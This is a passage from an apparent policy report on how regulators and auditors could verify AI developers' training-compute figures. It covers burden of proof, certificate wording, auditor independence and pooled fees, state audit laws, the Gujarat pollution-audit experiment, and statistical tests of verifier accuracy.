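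The physical comparison is weak. Plutonium leaves traces that a laboratory can date years later, whereas a finished training run leaves mainly records, which a developer can delete or rewrite. Chips also have many legitimate uses, so a verifier learns little from finding ten thousand of them. But a verifier dealing with a company has legal advantages that Blix lacked. A court can order the company to let inspectors in, and a regulator can stop it from selling its model. The nuclear example is a better guide to designing a procedure than to judging inspectors' chances of finding something. It is also a strong reason to let a verifier order a developer to preserve its logs as soon as a dispute begins. Article 75a gives the AI Office this power for AI systems, but the articles on models don't.

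### Who has to prove the figure

If the developer always bears the burden of proof, it has to show that its figure is right before the verifier accepts it. The reason for placing the burden there is that the developer has the evidence and chose what records to keep. But no developer can prove that it didn't use any other computation, so a verifier could keep asking for more evidence, and a start-up with a small model might spend more on proof than on training.

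If the verifier bears the burden of proof, developers are safe from speculative investigations, but a false report will often stand. In the earlier case, the developer's cloud bill was known and its utilisation was assumed to be 25 per cent. True utilisation above 28 per cent would put the model over the threshold, but the verifier can't prove it was that high because only the developer could have measured it.

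A shifting burden of proof avoids most of these problems. The verifier must first state a reasoned doubt in writing, citing specific evidence about the developer that, if correct, would put the model on the other side of the threshold. The cloud bill is enough, because it would put the model over the threshold at any utilisation above 28 per cent, which is quite ordinary. The developer must then answer that evidence. If it can't, the verifier treats the figure as unconfirmed and imposes a provisional result.

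The developer should have to answer only the doubt that the verifier raised. Suppose the developer in the first example admits that it had 12,000 chips but says that 8,000 of them were answering customers' questions, which leaves 11.52 million chip-hours to explain. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1.26 million of those hours would be enough to take the model past 10^25 FLOP. The developer would therefore have to account for about 89 per cent of the hours, perhaps with customers' bills and server logs, but it wouldn't have to prove anything about chips the verifier hadn't asked about.

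The EU AI Act already shifts the burden of proof to the provider, but only after a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider then has to show that the model isn't among the most capable. The Act doesn't specify who has to prove the compute figure itself. The Commission would probably have to prove that the model was above the threshold, since it would be alleging that the provider failed to notify it, but the provider holds most of the evidence.

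The developer should bear the burden of proof when the authority decides which duties apply, but not when it imposes a punishment. If a developer accidentally loses its logs and has to evaluate a model that was below the threshold, it loses some money and can reverse the result by finding better evidence. A fine for lying is an accusation of wrongdoing, so the authority should have to prove that the reported figure was false and that the developer was at least careless. Developers would still have reason to answer lawful requests, because refusing one is a separate offence that is easy to prove.

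The main risk of this arrangement is that a very low standard for doubt would in effect put the whole burden of proof on the developer. A rival's anonymous complaint, or a benchmark score that looks slightly high, shouldn't be enough by itself. The verifier should have to calculate how the evidence would change the compute total, because a doubt isn't worth a dispute if it couldn't move the model across a threshold.

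### From notice to appeal

A fair procedure would start with a written notice explaining the grounds for the objection, the evidence, how the objection affects the reported total, and which records the verifier wants. The notice should also order the developer to preserve everything relevant. The developer could have ten working days to produce existing records such as bills and logs, and longer to make its argument. The EU gives providers at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings that may lead to a fine, and limits the response to 50 pages plus annexes, which would be ample for a dispute about a compute calculation.

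Confidentiality can protect the developer from leaks, but it can also keep the developer from seeing the evidence against it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* requires the Commission and everyone working for it to protect trade secrets and source code. But the developer may need to see someone else's secrets to defend itself, such as a cloud company's records that also cover other customers. The European Commission's implementing regulation therefore lets a few named outside lawyers and technical experts read the unredacted file, while the developer's own staff see a redacted version. The outsiders can't pass on what they read, and they must tell the Commission if they join the developer within three years of the end of the investigation. In exceptional cases, the Commission may withhold a document even from them.

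Having an outside engineer review confidential evidence for the developer would work well for compute, since the engineer can check a chip-hour calculation without telling the developer where the numbers came from. It works less well for an employee's tip, because the wording alone may reveal who wrote it. The verifier should therefore base its objection on the records that the tip led it to.

The decision should state whether the figure is accepted, wrong or unconfirmed, give reasons, and set the date from which any duties apply. It should also be possible to reopen the decision, as the EU can if it closed a case on the basis of incomplete or misleading information. The EU has five years after the conduct ended to impose a fine, and each formal request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. A developer ought to keep its training records for at least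 as long, if only for its own protection.

The Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. The Court can cancel or reduce a fine, but it can also increase it. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the decision. This is the right default for a compute dispute, because otherwise a developer could delay its safety duties until the model was obsolete. The developer should be able to ask for a suspension if the duties would cause it serious and irreversible harm.

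Court cases like these often take years, which is too slow when a model may be replaced within months. A small panel of engineers and accountants who had no part in the original decision could perhaps rule on disputes about facts within 30 days. Disputes about the meaning of the counting rule should be able to go on to a court, because the answer will affect every other developer. If the objection arises from a forecast made before training, the notice, reply and panel ruling could all be finished before the model is released.

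### What a private verifier can do by contract

A developer can give a private verifier most of the access in the table by contract. The contract can require the developer to hand over documents, make staff available for interviews, and let inspectors into its own data centres to take measurements. It can also require the developer to have its cloud company send bills directly to the verifier, and to release employees from confidentiality agreements that would stop them from talking. A private verifier with a good contract could therefore see more than the Commission can under the AI Act, including the training cluster.

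The verifier's contract with the developer binds only those who sign it. A chip maker or a former employee can decline to help, and other customers of the developer's cloud provider haven't agreed to let anyone inspect their usage. The developer can also break the contract, or end it to avoid difficult questions. The verifier would then have to sue for damages, and winning them wouldn't establish how much compute the model used. A law could make it harder for the developer to break or end the contract by requiring certain access clauses and by obliging the verifier to report a refusal or a sudden dismissal to the regulator.

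A public authority should keep the powers that apply to people who never agreed to them, such as compelling records from third parties, entering premises without consent, and fining someone for a false statement. It should also be the one to issue the provisional result, because that result changes a company's legal duties. A private firm can report that it couldn't confirm a figure, but a public body should decide what follows and be answerable for that decision in court.

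Legislators can delegate some public powers to private bodies. Europe's notified bodies are often private companies, and they can suspend a certificate that a manufacturer needs to sell its product. The EU delegates less when it evaluates AI models. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the technical work, but it keeps the power to demand access and impose fines. Before appointing experts, it considers any contracts they have had with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. A compute verifier could work the same way, with private engineers measuring the chips under a public official's order.

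## What a certificate says and who appoints and pays the verifier

A verifier could have every power described above and still mislead people by certifying more than it checked. Accountants have dealt with this problem for decades. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose standards accountants follow in many countries, has separate rules for three kinds of work, each with its own wording for the accountant's report.

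In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client or a regulator chooses the steps in advance, and the accountant carries them out and reports the results without drawing a conclusion. For limited assurance, the accountant chooses the work, which is mostly questioning staff and looking for figures that don't make sense, and reports whether anything suggested a material error. For reasonable assurance, the accountant tests the underlying records until the risk of a wrong conclusion is low, then states that the figure is right in all material respects. The EU requires its emissions verifiers to provide reasonable assurance.

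Suppose a developer trained a model on 4,000 rented H100s for 60 days at 40 per cent utilisation and honestly reports 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The conclusions might read as follows.

| Kind of work | Sample conclusion |
|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | "We recalculated the total from the attestation's inputs and got 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The attestation and the cloud company's statement both give 5.76 million chip-hours. We express no opinion on the figure." |
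| Limited assurance | "We questioned the developer's engineers, recalculated the total and reviewed its chip-hours. Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the figure of 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP is materially misstated." |
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the figure of 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP is correct in all material respects under the Commission's 2025 guidelines. We treated as material any error that hid a total above 10^25 FLOP." |

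A form check supports only the opening sentence of the agreed-upon procedures report. The same kind of report could expose the developer in the first example if the procedures included the comparison of chip-hours. Limited assurance might miss the fraud if the verifier relied on conversations with staff. But under agreed-upon procedures, the accountant isn't responsible for whether the steps were sufficient. If the regulator forgot to ask for the cloud company's statement, the report would be accurate but of little use.

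To give reasonable assurance, the verifier needs measurements as well as the statement. They must be good enough to rule out the somewhat higher utilisation that would have taken the same chips past 10^25 FLOP. If the verifier can't get them, it should report the figure as unconfirmed instead of falling back on "nothing came to our attention", which many readers would take as confirmation. A law could help by reserving "certified" for reasonable assurance.

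### Four levels for auditing AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the safety and security of whole AI companies. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditors take on trust.

| Level | Typical evidence | What auditors assume about the company | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
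| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks of testing one system, plus selected documents and interviews | Its formal statements are largely true | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work, with samples of training logs, compute allocation records and wider interviews | It isn't actively deceiving them, and the samples are representative | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Years of access to all models and decisions, with detailed compute accounting | It may cut corners, but it hasn't compromised the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
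| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, tamper-evident logs, chip inspections and unannounced visits | It may cheat with great skill and resources | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, depended on large investments starting soon. Brundage and colleagues write that, at the time, AAL-3 was at least very difficult to achieve and AAL-4 was infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

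Neither of those levels would do much to confirm a compute figure. Under the paper's scheme, auditors at the lower levels would take claims about compute largely on trust. The paper lists undisclosed training runs among the things that both AAL-1 and AAL-2 would miss. It gives the sample conclusion that "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold" only at AAL-3.

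The scale grades confidence in everything a company does, which makes a compute check look harder than it often is. A cloud company's statement and good measurements of utilisation could support reasonable assurance about one model's figure, even if the verifier knew almost nothing else about the developer, but they couldn't show that the developer had no other large runs. A compute certificate should therefore give separate conclusions on the declared figure and on undeclared runs, because a single overall grade would hide the difference. The verifier will often have to write that it reached no conclusion on undeclared runs.

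### What the certificate should contain

For the honest developer with 4,000 chips, a usable certificate might contain the entries below.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 1.0, identified by a hash of its weights |
| Counting rule | The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 |
| Conclusion | Reasonable assurance that training compute was below 10^25 FLOP; no conclusion on other runs |
| Evidence examined | The cloud company's statement, logs of training speed, and saved weights from the start of the run |
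| Compute left out | Trial runs and a reward model, totalling 4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Records not examined | The developer's accounts with other cloud companies |
| Remaining uncertainty | 7.4 × 10^24 to 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Lapses if | Further training adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP |

A certificate must let readers distinguish compute that the counting rule excludes from records that nobody examined. The trial runs took place, and the verifier agrees that they don't count. The other cloud accounts, which nobody examined, might be empty or might contain half of the training run.

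Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold, because an AI system can change within days of an audit. The compute used to train version 1.0 will not change, so a fixed expiry date would mainly make the developer pay for the same calculation again. But developers keep training models after release, and under the Commission's rule the extra compute adds to the total. The certificate's limit of 8 × 10^23 FLOP for further training leaves a small margin below the threshold even if the true total is at the top of the range. If this developer released an update every month and used 10^23 FLOP for each, the certificate would lapse after eight updates.

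Anyone relying on the certificate would have to trust the developer to count the updates, so the verifier should ask for a short signed statement of the compute added with each update. A conclusion about undeclared runs should also state the dates it covers, because the verifier can account for a company's chips only over a stated period.

Other events should reopen a certificate even if the developer does no more training. An employee might report missing chips, a cloud company might correct its statement, or someone might discover that the run began from an older model's weights. If the counting rule changes, people could no longer use the old conclusion to decide which duties apply, even though the change doesn't make that conclusion false.

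Developers may object to publishing the exact figure because it reveals roughly what they spent. The public mainly needs to know whether the model is above the threshold, which version and counting rule the conclusion covers, and who verified it and at what level of assurance. The regulator should have the full report. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar split, in which the company may publish a summary if the auditor attests that it is fair.

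The public part of a certificate would be better in an official register than in a document on the developer's website, because people keep circulating a document after the verifier has withdrawn it. The register should also distinguish certificates that lapsed after further training from those withdrawn because the figure was wrong. A verifier may be slow to withdraw a certificate, since doing so usually means admitting a mistake. The regulator therefore needs the power to withdraw one itself.

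### Who chooses and pays

In the simplest arrangement, the developer chooses and pays the verifier. Brundage and colleagues support banning fees that depend on the result but consider the ban insufficient, because an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient this year even if the fee is fixed. They would like the industry to move away from direct payment before it grows much larger, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

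Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other professions often set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Such a limit would be hard to apply to compute verification because there are so few developers. If ten developers paying equal fees were split evenly between two verifiers, each would supply 20 per cent of its verifier's income. A verifier would need at least seven such clients to stay under 15 per cent. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors may need other kinds of work.

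Pooled fees would deal with this more directly. Every developer that files an attestation would pay into a fund, from which the regulator would pay verifiers at set rates. The regulator could also assign verifiers at random from those with the right skills and no conflict of interest. Verifiers could then object without losing business, and developers couldn't choose a lenient one. The next section describes an experiment with pollution auditors in India that tested a combination of these measures.

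Random assignment has drawbacks. A new verifier has to learn how the developer's job logs work, and the draw might select an accounting firm when the dispute is about reused weights. The regulator could assign each verifier for three years, which would preserve some of that knowledge but replace the verifier before it became too close to the developer. In American financial auditing, the lead partner on a public company's audit has to rotate after five years. If a law lets developers choose their verifier, it should at least make them disclose every verifier they approached and every engagement that ended early.

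Personal conflicts of interest are harder to avoid because the people who best understand large training runs have often worked for the companies that run them, and many still own shares in those companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding equity in the company under audit but let others on the team hold it if they disclose it. They also suggest that someone who recently left a developer could work on a narrow technical question under an independent lead. When checking a compute report, that person might explain how the training software records recomputation, while someone else decides whether to accept the developer's figure.

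### Accreditation, oversight and liability

ISO/IEC 17029 is an existing standard for organisations that check other people's claims. It requires a verification body to be impartial and competent, to have insurance or reserves to cover its liabilities, and not to act as a consultant on any claim it verifies. A national accreditation body can assess a verifier against these requirements and suspend its accreditation if it falls short. In the standard, "verification" means confirming that a claim about the past is true, and "validation" means confirming that a claim about the future is plausible. A compute verifier would therefore validate the developer's forecast before training and verify its attestation afterwards, and it should issue a different certificate for each.

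ISO/IEC 17029 is a general standard that has to be combined with a programme setting the rules for a particular kind of claim, such as which evidence counts and how large an error is material. Nobody appears to have written such a programme for training compute. Without one, accreditation would show that a verifier was well run, but not that it could tell a chip's 8-bit peak speed from its 16-bit peak speed.

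Someone also has to check the verifiers' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The new body would set standards, inspect audits and revoke credentials. To check the verification of compute reports, it could reopen a few of the verifiers' files each year and get the cloud company's statement directly from the company.

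The threat of losing accreditation may not be enough to deter carelessness, and the PIP litigation suggests that courts could take many years to decide whether a certifier is liable. A compute law could let the regulator fine a verifier that skipped a required step or ignored a contradiction in its own file. It shouldn't punish a verifier just because a figure was wrong, since a skilful fraud can deceive even a careful verifier. Such penalties might also lead the few qualified firms to refuse to work for developers close to a threshold, which most need checking. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, provided it doesn't leave injured people without a remedy.

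### The rules in Illinois and California

Of the three states with laws on frontier models, only Illinois requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. Large developers must have an audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

Illinois's SB 315, as enacted, lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, and the developer must give it all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets but would make a compute check awkward, because the verifier has to repeat calculations.

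The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's main section, explains any material deviations and assesses internal controls. The report must also describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of it. An earlier version of the Illinois bill set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation by a developer that failed to have an audit, but no penalties for an auditor that did one badly.

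The act mentions compute only in its definition of a frontier model, which sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. The auditor therefore has no duty to certify a compute figure, but may still have to check compute indirectly. A covered developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, so an auditor checking for missing reports has to know which models passed the threshold. If a developer acknowledged one such model and described another as slightly smaller, the auditor could reasonably ask for the second model's training records. Auditors in Illinois may therefore do some checking of compute, but only at companies that already admit they are covered.

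California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, but neither requires an AI developer to hire one. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. By 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how to choose them and when to suspend them. The grounds for suspension it must consider include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

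If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out to one of the state's standards is relevant to the case but doesn't settle it. The same rule would be sensible for compute certificates, because a developer shouldn't be able to end a dispute about its figure by producing one. But the act has no rule on what happens to an organisation's past audits if the state suspends the organisation. A compute law would need one, since the organisation might have been suspended because its certificates were wrong.

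The other law, AB 1405, covers anyone who sells certain AI audits. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors will have to register with the state from January 2029, sign and date a statement that they followed the law's rules, and turn down work if an interest or relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company they are auditing during the audit. Earlier drafts would have extended that ban for 12 months after the audit. The final law does not, so its ban is weaker than the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

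Neither SB 813 nor the digest of AB 1405 mentions training compute. SB 813 defines an AI audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A developer has to know its compute to tell whether SB 53 covers it, so a voluntary audit of its compute records might fit that definition. But the state will designate organisations for their skill in assessing risk, and some may never have checked a bill for chip-hours against other records. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards future audit requirements. A later law on compute could use the registry, but it would need its own test of auditors' competence.

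### Federal plans

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a process for government access to new models for up to 30 days before release (Executive Order 14409). De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reports that participation is voluntary and that the White House intends to keep the framework secret. She expects companies might be allowed to announce that a model completed the review. Readers of such an announcement, like readers of a vague certificate, couldn't tell what had been examined.

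A bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would go further by setting a threshold of 10^26 operations and requiring independent audits and security testing. It had not become law when De Mooy wrote in August. If Congress passed it, it could also affect the audits in Illinois, because the state may let developers comply instead with a designated federal law that has equivalent audit requirements. Like Erben and colleagues, De Mooy regards a compute threshold only as a screen, and she wants regulators to combine it with tests of dangerous capabilities. Nobody should therefore present a compute certificate as evidence that a model is safe.

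### Cost, expertise and capture

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the highest levels several million dollars a year. For a $7 million training run at the EU's higher threshold, AAL-1 would add 4 to 9 per cent and AAL-2 at least 14 per cent, which a start-up would notice. A run at the American threshold costs roughly ten times as much, so a $1 million AAL-2 audit would add about 1.4 per cent. These estimates include testing what the models can do, which a compute verifier could skip, so checking one figure against a cloud company's records should cost far less.

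The Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year running the system under a 2025 version of AB 1405, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Registration fees could cover some of this, but if only a few firms registered, the fees might be high enough to keep small ones out. The earlier version of Illinois's bill instead charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering the act. This is already close to a pooled fee, and a legislature could extend the charge to cover auditors' fees.

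Scarce expertise is a more serious problem than cost. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If each of 200 attestations took one person four weeks, the work would occupy about 18 people for a year, and many of them could be accountants. That seems manageable, but it would be much less so if every attestation required repeating part of the training, or if developers well below the threshold also had to file. A regulator short of engineers should reserve them for cases involving disputed utilisation, reused weights or company-owned data centres.

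The shortage also makes capture more likely, meaning that verifiers come to serve the companies they check. A few large developers could supply most of a verifier's income, hire away its best staff and dominate the groups that write the standards. SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors have some reason to stop each other from getting special treatment, but they all benefit from a counting rule that leaves out activities that use a lot of compute. The auditors have interests too. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work for organisations that assess AI systems and would gain customers if governments adopted the paper's recommendations.

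Pooled fees remove the most direct pressure on verifiers, and public officials can keep the final decision on counting rules and materiality. These measures do less about verifiers who hope to work for a developer one day. A cooling-off period would help, but one lasting years would deter many good engineers from becoming verifiers. A year might be a fair compromise for those who sign certificates, with a shorter period for specialists who worked on only one part of the check.

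## Measuring whether verifiers catch false figures

A verifier can be independent, accredited and well paid and still miss false figures. Measuring its accuracy means comparing its decisions with the truth and calculating two rates. The detection rate is the share of false attestations that it refuses to certify, and the false-objection rate is the share of true attestations that it wrongly challenges. Both rates are needed because a verifier could detect every false attestation by refusing all attestations, or avoid false objections by approving all of them.

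A figure should count as false only if it is materially misstated. Otherwise, a verifier could raise its detection rate by reporting harmless errors. Figures that a verifier cannot confirm should be counted separately, because some of the developers who reported them will be honest.

### What a certificate is worth

Let p be the share of attestations that are false, d the detection rate and f the false-objection rate. The share of certified figures that are false is then

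p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table applies this to 1,000 attestations, 100 of them false. All the rates are invented for illustration, because nobody has measured them for training compute.

| | Form check | Substance check |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 20% | 80% |
| False-objection rate | 2% | 5% |
| False attestations certified | 80 | 20 |
| True attestations certified | 882 | 855 |
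| **Certified figures that are false** | **8.3%** | **2.3%** |
| Honest developers challenged | 18 | 45 |

Without any check, 10 per cent of the figures would be false, so a form check with these rates adds little assurance beyond the developer's signature. The substance check removes most of the false figures but challenges 27 more honest developers than the form check does. Its objections are still right more often (80 out of 125, compared with 20 out of 38) because it catches four times as many false reports.

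The result also depends heavily on how many developers lie. Suppose half of the reports just below a threshold are false, which is possible because those developers gain most from understating. Then 45 per cent of the figures that passed the form check would be false, compared with 17 per cent of those that passed the substance check. A certificate is therefore less reliable for a figure just below the threshold than for an average one, even if the verifier is equally careful with both.

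### When a false report pays

A developer that considers only money will report honestly if

q · F > G

where q is the chance that the authority discovers and punishes a false report, F is the penalty and G is the gain from understating. The verifier's scope affects q as much as its skill does. Suppose that the gain is $10 million, as in the earlier examples, that the detection rates are those in the table above, and that every detected lie leads to the penalty.

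| What the verifier checks | Chance of discovery | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| The form of every attestation | 20% | $50 million |
| The same, plus the substance of a random fifth | 32% | $31 million |
| The substance of every attestation | 80% | $12.5 million |
| Only filed attestations, when the developer files none | 0% | No penalty is enough |

The first two rows are too optimistic for a developer that adjusts all its inputs to match, because only the random substance checks could catch it. It would have a 16 per cent chance of being discovered, so the penalty would have to be about $63 million to deter it.

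As checks on filed reports improve, a dishonest developer has more reason not to file at all. If a search for undeclared runs had even a 10 per cent chance of finding one, a $100 million penalty would be enough to deter a developer who stood to gain $10 million.

Better detection should also make certificates more reliable by deterring developers from lying. If the substance check reduced the share of false attestations from 10 per cent to 5, the share of certified figures that are false would fall from 2.3 per cent to about 1.1.

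### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that a regulator can change these rates comes from pollution audits in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with that regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Of the 473 plants that had to be audited in two industrial regions, they randomly chose about half for the new system.

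In the old system, a plant chose its auditor and paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, giving 52,500 rupees per audit to the half of the auditors whose readings were closest to these back-checks and 35,000 to the worst quarter.

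Near the end of the second year, the colleges made unannounced back-checks at plants in both groups. Under the old system, auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. They seem to have invented many of these figures. For particulates, a form of air pollution, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass.

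These results convert roughly into the rates used above, assuming that auditors rarely reported a clean reading as a dirty one. Under the old system, about 44 per cent of readings were really over the limit and auditors reported about 16 per cent as over it, a detection rate of roughly a third. Under the new system, the detection rate was about 86 per cent. The share of passed readings that were false fell from about one in three to one in twelve.

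The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28 per cent. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues explain that more accurate reports changed the behaviour of the plants that expected the regulator to punish them. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases when pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

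### Which part worked

The experiment can't directly separate the effects of the changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still get work, even with some back-checks. If nobody checked the readings, auditors could collect the higher fee and still invent them.

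The evidence about individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution jumped at plants in the new system when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though the study had no comparison group without it. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly in the new one, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted better auditors. Firms also became more accurate at plants in the old system after a back-check of one of their clients, so the possibility of a second visit probably mattered too.

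Gujarat kept the random assignment of auditors. According to J-PAL, the regulator's software has assigned them automatically since 2015, so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice.

### Whether it would work for AI developers

The Gujarat auditors had a strong incentive not to measure, but they weren't deceived. The new system gave them the money and a reason to measure. The experiment is therefore good evidence for pooled fees, random assignment and back-checks as remedies for lenient verifiers. It is much weaker evidence about a verifier that tries hard but sees only what the developer wants it to see, as TÜV did at PIP, according to the German courts.

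A back-check was also easier there because the second team could return to the same chimney and take another sample. A training run is over by the time anyone checks it. A team that re-examines the same logs can discover that the first verifier was careless, but to discover that the logs are false, it would need new evidence, such as a statement from the cloud company, or would have to repeat part of the training.

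The small size of the market is another difficulty. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only two or three firms can verify compute, a developer can win favor with all of them, and random assignment does little. Duflo and colleagues say reputation may give auditors better incentives in a concentrated market, but that recent American experience suggests this isn't enough without oversight. They also think longer assignments may be better where an auditor has to spend time learning a client's books, as a verifier would with a developer's job logs.

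The new system didn't bring in the plants that avoided audits. About 30 per cent of the plants in each group filed no report in the first year, and in both years the difference between the groups could have been due to chance. Some of these plants had closed or weren't covered, but the researchers suspect that especially dirty ones were avoiding audits. A compute verifier with perfect incentives would have the same problem with developers that never file.

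### What inspectors find in financial audits

Every year the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American auditors, reviews some audits by the largest firms and publishes the share that the auditor signed off on without enough evidence. For the four largest firms, this share was 12 per cent in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. It rose to 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports 2025 rates of 34 per cent for BDO and 33 per cent for Grant Thornton, the next two largest firms.

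These rates don't measure how often auditors catch false figures. The PCAOB (2026) found such deficiencies in three of the 64 Deloitte audits it reviewed, but warns that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts are materially wrong. An auditor can reach the right answer despite skipping a step, and a skilful fraud can escape an auditor who follows every step. The inspectors also choose most audits because the work looks risky, so the rate for all audits could be quite different.

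The recent fall is hard to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the rate would have been between 14 and 17 per cent if the earlier trend had continued, and argues that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget. The post calls this explanation speculative because the process is confidential.

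Other results don't settle the matter. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that regulators around the world found problems in 35 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2025, slightly more than the year before, but regulators may count problems differently. The PCAOB itself faulted 66 per cent of the brokerage audits it inspected that year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026), so it was still finding faults in at least one kind of audit.

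Inspection results for compute verifiers would be ambiguous. If the share of files found deficient fell from 20 to 8 per cent, the verifiers might have improved or the inspector might have become less strict. To tell the difference, the regulator would need some cases in which it already knew whether the reported figure was correct.

### Four ways to test a compute verifier

The most direct test is to plant errors. With the developer's permission, the regulator takes a genuine attestation, changes it so that the figure is false, removes the names and mixes the file with the verifier's ordinary work. A verifier that misses 10 per cent of errors has a 0.9^n chance of catching all n planted errors, which is 5.2 per cent for 28 errors and 4.7 per cent for 29. The regulator therefore needs 29 planted errors, all caught, to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the verifier misses fewer than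 10 per cent. If the verifier misses one, the regulator needs 46 in total to reach the same conclusion, and if it misses two, 61.

The conclusion applies only to the kinds of error in the test. A verifier that catches 29 power-of-ten errors might still accept a report in which the developer declared only a third of its chips and a third of its training data. The test has to include lies of that kind, along with outside evidence that contradicts them, such as a cloud company's statement of the true chip-hours. It should also include honest attestations with untidy records. If the test has 59 of these and the verifier accepts them all, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that the verifier wrongly objects to fewer than 5 per cent of such attestations.

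In a blind repetition, a second team checks the same attestation without knowing what the first team decided. This mainly measures consistency, but it can also give a rough estimate of what both teams missed. Suppose that across a set of files the first team finds eight errors and the second finds six, and four of them are the same. The second team found half of the first team's errors, so its six are probably about half of all errors, which suggests a total of about 12. The teams found ten between them, so about two remain. This estimate assumes that the teams' mistakes are unrelated. If both rely on the same falsified logs, they will miss the same lies and the estimate will be too low.

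Back-checks, like those in Gujarat, bring in new evidence, so they can expose errors that both teams would miss. They are best for real attestations, where nobody knows the truth in advance.

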